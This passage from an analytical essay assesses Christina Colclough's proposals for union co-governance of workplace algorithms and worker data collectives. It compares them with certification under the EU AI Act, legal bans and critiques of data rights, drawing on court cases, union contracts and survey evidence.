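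Her other safeguards are strong cyber security, strict internal rules and the regulator. The design rules of *Gig2Gether* (2025), a data-sharing tool for gig workers, add a useful one by barring workers from seeing each other's identifiable work data. None of these measures determines who pays when they fail. The GDPR makes the organisation in charge of the data liable for damage caused by its violations, but a small non-profit may have no money, and compensation does not give a worker their job back. The TUC complains that non-profit bodies have no guidance on how to hold such data lawfully with little risk of liability.

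### Credit unions and the sale of data

Colclough proposes that credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, could start a collective. She had helped develop the idea in a white paper with MIT researchers and staff of MIT's credit union. In *Data Cooperatives*, Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) argue that citizens formed unions and cooperative banks when industry and finance became too powerful, and that they now need a similar counterweight to the companies that hold their data.

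Under the plan, credit unions would keep copies of their members' data, negotiate over its use, warn members of surveillance and audit the companies involved. Credit unions have almost 100 million members in the United States. They already look after sensitive records and, as fiduciaries, must by law act in their members' interest. Many share their membership with a trade union, and most use common software, so the technology could spread quickly. Trade unions would lead the change, first winning data rights, mainly through collective bargaining.

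The white paper calls all this "technically and legally straightforward". Colclough quotes the phrase, but says in the same essay that the legal structures are not yet in place. Storing a copy of a member's file may well be straightforward, but auditing her employer is not, because a credit union has no right to inspect the employer's systems. Neither text addresses the credit union's conflict of interest as a lender. A lender would like to see a record of falling hours or poor ratings before approving a loan, so the credit union would have to keep its loan officers from seeing the pooled data.

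The collective also needs an income. Colclough leaves it to the statutes whether it may sell datasets for the members' benefit, which is hard to reconcile with her opposition to the commodification of workers. Her chief example, the American cooperative Driver's Seat, gave ride-hail and delivery drivers a free app for tracking their earnings and sold aggregate data to municipalities, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Freedman (2023), who writes about consumers in *Data Unions*, rejects such income for members because payment could tempt people to hand over even more data.

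A collective that sells only aggregate data protects its members' names, but buyers can still draw inferences that affect workers outside the collective. A city may use drivers' data to plan its streets, but a platform could use the same data to learn how little drivers will accept for a trip. Colclough can reply that members vote on sales and can set limits, but non-members have no vote, and the collective has little control over the data once it is sold. A collective should accept the same ban on selling data that Colclough now recommends for employers, even though it would then need subscriptions or grants.

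Sales did not sustain Driver's Seat for long. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, lists finding funding and competing for market share as challenges. The app, which drivers once owned through the cooperative, now belongs to a research group at Princeton University, and former members have to open new accounts, according to the Workers Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. The app is still free, and drivers now contribute their data to academic research. A Princeton thesis, *Designing for Efficiency* (2025), found that the app had lacked regular updates and no longer fully met drivers' needs.

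### What exists today

No union appears to have built the full model. WeClock is still available in Apple's App Store, where it has a 2020 copyright notice and a single rating. Unions and researchers have used it in pilots, which last only as long as the campaign or grant behind them. Four years after Colclough's essay, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Rao and colleagues, 2024) still listed governance, privacy, trust and long-term survival as open questions.

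The worker representatives at a HIIG workshop had more basic problems. They often did not know what data and methods were available, and they struggled to get data from management. Unions had similar problems in the mid-twentieth century, when they demanded to see employers' time studies but seldom made their own because the work was tedious and expensive and required expertise that few unions had.

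The TUC wants unions to act as non-profit data intermediaries and calls lack of funding a key barrier. Its examples of pooling include Driver's Seat and Worker Info Exchange, neither of which is a union. Worker Info Exchange requests data on workers' behalf and combines the results. The TUC shares Colclough's doubts about consent and wants a collective agreement to set the terms when an employer proposes to send workers' data to a commercial intermediary.

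The closest thing to a union-run pool is FairFare, which Princeton researchers built with the union Colorado Independent Drivers United. Drivers consent to share data from their ride-hailing accounts, and the tool calculates what share of the fares the platforms keep, according to Princeton Computer Science's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. It is limited to this one question in one industry, and it does not require inferences or a transnational regulator. Legislation can also provide part of the answer, as with a Colorado law described in CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* that requires the companies to show drivers, at the end of each ride, what the passenger paid.

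## Rival views and the evidence from union contracts

Colorado's law covers every ride-hail driver in the state, union member or not. Bargaining there cannot match that coverage, which helps explain why many people who share Colclough's worries about algorithmic management would not start with bargaining. Some would require software to be certified before employers can buy it, and others would ban its worst uses by law. Some researchers sympathetic to unions fear that data rights may distract unions from the harder work of building power.

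### Certifying the software

Colclough's complaint about "managerial fuzz" is an argument for certification. If employers buy most of their systems and few managers can explain them, someone with access to the code and training data should test each product before it goes on sale. The tests would protect every worker whose employer buys the product, union member or not. Shop stewards aren't expected to negotiate product safety standards, such as how much weight a ladder must bear. Once a product has passed, employers can assess how they use it, since they know their workplaces better than an outside inspector does.

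The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes roughly this approach. It follows the EU's product safety model for toys and machinery, according to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), and generally treats software that carries out an employer's functions as high-risk. The homecare scheduler would very probably count as high-risk, because it assigns visits partly by workers' personal characteristics.

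Colclough criticised the draft Act in her 2023 interview with Pondering AI. She asked how anyone could certify a machine learning system that keeps changing, and said certification made sense to her only with regular checks afterwards. The final text partly addresses her concern. The law professor Veena Dubal explains in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) that vendors must manage and test for risks throughout a product's life, including after the sale. Colclough could make the better objection that vendors cannot test choices employers make later. A scheduler can pass every test and still overload care workers if their employer sets the minimum visit at 15 minutes instead of 30.

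She also objected that industry dominates the bodies that write the standards, though her figure of 99.9 per cent is a guess. Her claim that an ISO standard costs tens of thousands of dollars is wrong, since one usually costs a few hundred at most. But her worry about industry's dominance is sound, because the law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to an official European standard, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Whoever writes the standard therefore decides much of what the law means in practice. The European Trade Union Confederation can help write the standards but has no vote.

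Colclough's third complaint was that management could assess its own systems without showing anyone the result. Under the final Act, the vendor does the main assessment, usually without an outside certifier, and authorities can demand the documents. The employer has fewer duties. It must tell workers and their representatives that it is using a high-risk system but, as Dubal points out, need not explain how the system sets pay or rates people. Workers have no say in these assessments, so this part of her objection still applies. The Act lets member states allow collective agreements that protect workers better, which leaves room for her remedy.

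Certification will not help anyone soon either. The rules for workplace systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first official standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Until the rules apply, a union that wants notice of a new system must rely on the GDPR, national law or its own agreement.

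### Laws for everyone

A law can reach workers whom no union represents. In the United States, they make up nearly 90 per cent of the workforce, or about 130 million people, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Dubal puts the share of non-union workers in the EU at roughly 77 per cent. That figure overstates how many lack coverage, because European agreements often cover people who never joined a union. In France, only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees.

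Employers can also use monitoring to stop a union from forming. EPIC describes employers using it to identify and obstruct workers who organise. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) cites surveys of American union organisers about elections in private companies. They reported that employers used monitoring tools against the union in 14 per cent of elections between 1999 and 2003, and in 32 per cent between 2016 and 2021. Colclough's strategy depends on having a union, which workers in these companies may never get.

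Dubal wants the law to forbid automated systems from setting wages, determining the rules for dismissal or dismissing anyone, much as a minimum wage law bans low pay instead of only making employers disclose it. A regulator could enforce such bans without waiting for a union. Italy's data protection authority used existing law in 2021 to fine the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each. OnLabor reports that their systems had scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results.

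The EU has gone furthest in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through digital platforms. It forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state and gives workers a right to an explanation and human review of automated decisions. Platforms must assess the effects of their systems every two years and share the results with workers' representatives. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive still allows software to set pay, and it generally does nothing for a care worker whose agency uses ordinary scheduling software. Dubal wrote in January 2025 that the European Commission was considering similar rules for other workers.

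Colclough replies that she wants laws too. Her first proposal in the 2023 interview was a legal duty on employers to govern the systems they buy. She and Dubal therefore differ mainly over what the law should do. Dubal wants legislators to prohibit harmful practices, while Colclough mainly wants them to strengthen workers' representatives, who would then settle the details.

Colclough could add that a ban works only for harms that legislators can define in advance. They can forbid dismissal by algorithm, but they can hardly decide how many clients a care worker should visit in a hilly district. Laws also need someone in the workplace to notice when an employer breaks them. As evidence, she could cite the European workers who tell her they have never been informed of the tools in use.

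### Data rights as a distraction

In *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) draw on the labour movement's own concerns to question the emphasis on data. They cite Colclough among those who call for workers' data rights and for co-governance. They reviewed six documents that British unions and the TUC published between 2018 and 2021, and in 2021 they interviewed senior officials from 15 union organisations. They chose organisations for their relevance and from existing contacts, and deliberately looked beyond gig work.

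The officials had found data rights useful because the GDPR gave them a way to raise monitoring with employers, even under a government hostile to unions and in workplaces without a collective agreement. Some had also won limits by contract. The Communication Workers Union accepted a system at Royal Mail that scans staff in and out, on condition that the company did not link the data to pay. Unison and Prospect agreed with the Environment Agency on limits to surveillance in engineers' vans, after members feared that managers would use it to track them.

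But the gains were piecemeal. The transport union TSSA restricted some uses of vehicle trackers and wearable devices but could not get an agreement on body-worn cameras. An official of the Communication Workers Union complained that companies could abandon agreements that no longer suited them, because British collective agreements are not normally legally binding. Another official saw a dilemma in helping to govern a system at all, since a union that does so is "sort of sanctioning its use".

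From this, Dencik and colleagues conclude that data rights matter most where workers already have power in the workplace. Elsewhere, the rights may distract unions from building that power and may even make oppressive technology look legitimate. The interviews support the first conclusion well. They show that some officials worry about the second, but not that any union has recruited fewer members or fought fewer disputes because it took up data issues. Testing that would require comparing how unions with and without data campaigns spend their time and money.

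Colclough could reply that co-governance is itself a form of workplace power when it includes a right to reject a system. That reply works for a union that can refuse to sign, but a weak union with a committee seat and no veto still has the problem the official described. Colclough had also looked beyond the workplace before the criticism appeared. In a 2023 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she and Kate Lappin of PSI urged unions to join with communities and influence public policy on digitalisation.

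### Information and leverage

Everyone in this debate wants workers to know more about the systems that manage them, but they disagree about what workers can do with the knowledge. Uber and Ola drivers have tested this in court. Worker Info Exchange and a British drivers' union supported eight Uber drivers who asked how the company set pay and allocated trips, and three Ola drivers who wanted to understand their dismissals. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for both groups in April 2023.

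Dubal recounts that the drivers gained little from winning. Ola listed factors it used to allocate trips, including cancellation history, distance from the customer and a "fraud probability score", but did not disclose how much each one counted. The rules had also changed in the three years since the drivers filed their claims. By January 2025, Uber had paid a high penalty rather than give the drivers adequate information.

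Dubal sees a deeper problem in systems that judge workers against each other. According to leaked Amazon documents she cites, the company dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom quarter. If one worker learns this rule, she can save her job by working faster. If all her colleagues learn it and speed up too, a quarter of the workers will still be at the bottom, and everyone will be more tired. So telling workers about such a rule may make their work worse.

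This is strong evidence against relying on transparency alone, but it is weaker against Colclough, because the drivers had a union to help them in court but no collective agreement through which to change the rules. A union that learns of the bottom-quarter rule can bargain for a fixed standard or for the rule's removal, rather than help members beat it. Dubal herself reports that data requests helped some drivers get their jobs back. She also expects the evidence of tight control to help drivers prove that they are employees, so that they could gain the protections of employment law.

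Hotels in Las Vegas gave housekeepers smartphones with an app that told them which room to clean next and let managers rearrange the list in real time. The app sent them back and forth across the hotel and added to their workload. The housekeepers recorded where it sent them and mapped their zigzag routes. According to Colclough and Lappin's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, thousands of them used this evidence to win contract language that preserved their right to decide the order of their rooms while still using the phone.

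The housekeepers did not need to see the algorithm or file a data access request, because they could observe its results as they walked. Their Culinary Union also represents tens of thousands of casino and hotel workers and can credibly threaten a strike. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the maps from that of the union's strength. Colclough and Lappin give no figures for walking or workload after the change.

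### How many workers have such clauses

Hertel-Fernandez provides the best estimate of how many union members in the United States have contract clauses on electronic monitoring and automated tools. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,634 union members for him in January and February 2025, asking which of six kinds of clause their own collective agreements contained. Thirty-eight per cent reported at least one. The most common, reported by 23 per cent, was a duty to notify workers before introducing a tool. A right to correct the data was among the rarest, at 12 per cent.

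Hertel-Fernandez concludes that most union members lack such clauses, but his figures do not establish this. Only about 20 per cent said their agreement had none of the six, while 42 per cent did not know what it contained. Among members who gave a definite answer, about two thirds reported a clause. The true share could be well above the 38 per cent who reported one, or below it if some of them were mistaken. He also calls three or more clauses "quite rare", although 18 per cent of all members reported that many, nearly half of those who reported any.

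Members who reported a clause also felt better informed and more influential. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the tools 0.55 points higher than other members did, and their input into technology at work 0.75 points higher, after allowing for demographics, sector and union. The results differed by type of clause:

| Clause | Linked to better understanding of the tools | Linked to more influence over technology |
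|---|---|---|
| Notice before introducing a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of how the employer uses data | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct data | Yes | Yes |
| Right to dispute decisions | Yes | No |
| Access to data | No | Yes |
| Limits on data collection | No | No |

These are correlations, as Hertel-Fernandez stresses. A good clause may give workers influence, but members who already feel influential may also read their agreement more closely or assume that it protects them. Limits on data collection may still help workers in ways that the last row of the table doesn't capture. A care worker whose employer is barred from tracking her after hours has gained some privacy, even if she feels no more powerful. The survey measured what members believe, so it cannot show whether the clauses exist, whether employers obey them, or whether pay, workload or injuries improved. Researchers could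 check whether the clauses exist by comparing members' answers with their contracts.

About a quarter of members said they had no influence over technology at work even though they understood the tools. Members whose union had prepared for a strike, or had invited them into bargaining sessions, were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause. This fits Dencik and colleagues' view that unions need broader power to make use of data rights, although it too is only a correlation.

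Low coverage is the harder problem for Colclough's case. If unions represent little more than a tenth of American workers and 38 per cent of members know of a clause, only about 4 per cent of the workforce knows it is covered by one. Workers in retail and in transport and warehousing report high exposure to monitoring tools, but the sectors with the most exposure are not the ones where union members report the most clauses.

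Some unions are extending the protection. The president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, told Axios that it has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Its members at Politico took management to arbitration over AI tools, and in late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract. The ruling is better evidence than the number of contracts because it shows that an AI provision bound an employer.

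For everyone else, the obstacle is labour law. American employers must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and working conditions, but the courts leave many basic business decisions to management. An employer that illegally fires an organiser usually owes back pay but no fine. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, therefore urges legislators to pass bills like the PRO Act, which would introduce fines. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes bargaining for whole sectors and boards that set standards for an industry. Both would suit Colclough, since UNI's 2017 principles already said that sectoral agreements could include data rights. But under these proposals, bargaining can reach most American workers only after legislators act.

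### Skills, and the use of Colclough's tools

Certification leaves the technical work to specialists, whereas co-governance asks stewards and managers to do much of it themselves. Colclough concedes that managers are not ready, and she criticizes existing audits and impact assessments for assuming that managers understand the systems they are dealing with. Unions are not fully ready either. Dencik and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which found that European unions' interest in the subject had grown quickly but had produced little that negotiators could use. Many members in Hertel-Fernandez's survey did not know their own contract, so they could hardly have used its clauses.

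Unions can acquire the skills if they pay for them. In 2018 UNITE HERE, the Culinary Union's parent organisation, made a substantial commitment to work on technology, which it has continued under a new president, according to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. The British union Unite has negotiated for workplace technology representatives, who are trained much as safety representatives are and bring what they learn to the bargaining table. A small union of care workers would probably have to share such representatives or specialists with other unions.

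Colclough's training and guides are meant to fill this gap. With PSI, she completed a three-year project that trained union leaders, bargaining officials and lawyers around the world and set up regional hubs to pass the knowledge on to local unions. PSI also helps its member unions negotiate a "digital right of entry", which extends a union's right to enter a workplace to include knowing what technology the employer uses there. This is evidence of demand for her tools, but not that unions which use them win better terms or that their members then work under fairer systems.

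The Australian case that she and Lappin describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review comes closer to a result. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government used an automated system to demand repayments from around half a million welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Community and Public Sector Union, a PSI affiliate whose members run the welfare system, repeatedly raised concerns. It has since negotiated clauses that let workers blow the whistle on unethical uses of algorithms.

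The clauses address a real weakness, because staff who see a system go wrong need protection when they report it. But Colclough and Lappin overstate their case when they write that the scandal would never have happened if the people affected had had a say. The union did speak up, and the government carried on until the courts intervened. As in the Dutch case, warning about the system was not enough without the power to stop it. Colclough and Lappin cite no case in which a worker has used the new clauses, and they do not link the clauses to Colclough's own guides.

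Co-governance could produce better evidence. Colclough recommends logs of predicted and actual outcomes, each of which would cover one workplace. If several were published alongside figures from similar workplaces without the clauses, other unions would learn far more from them than from the number of officials who have attended a course.
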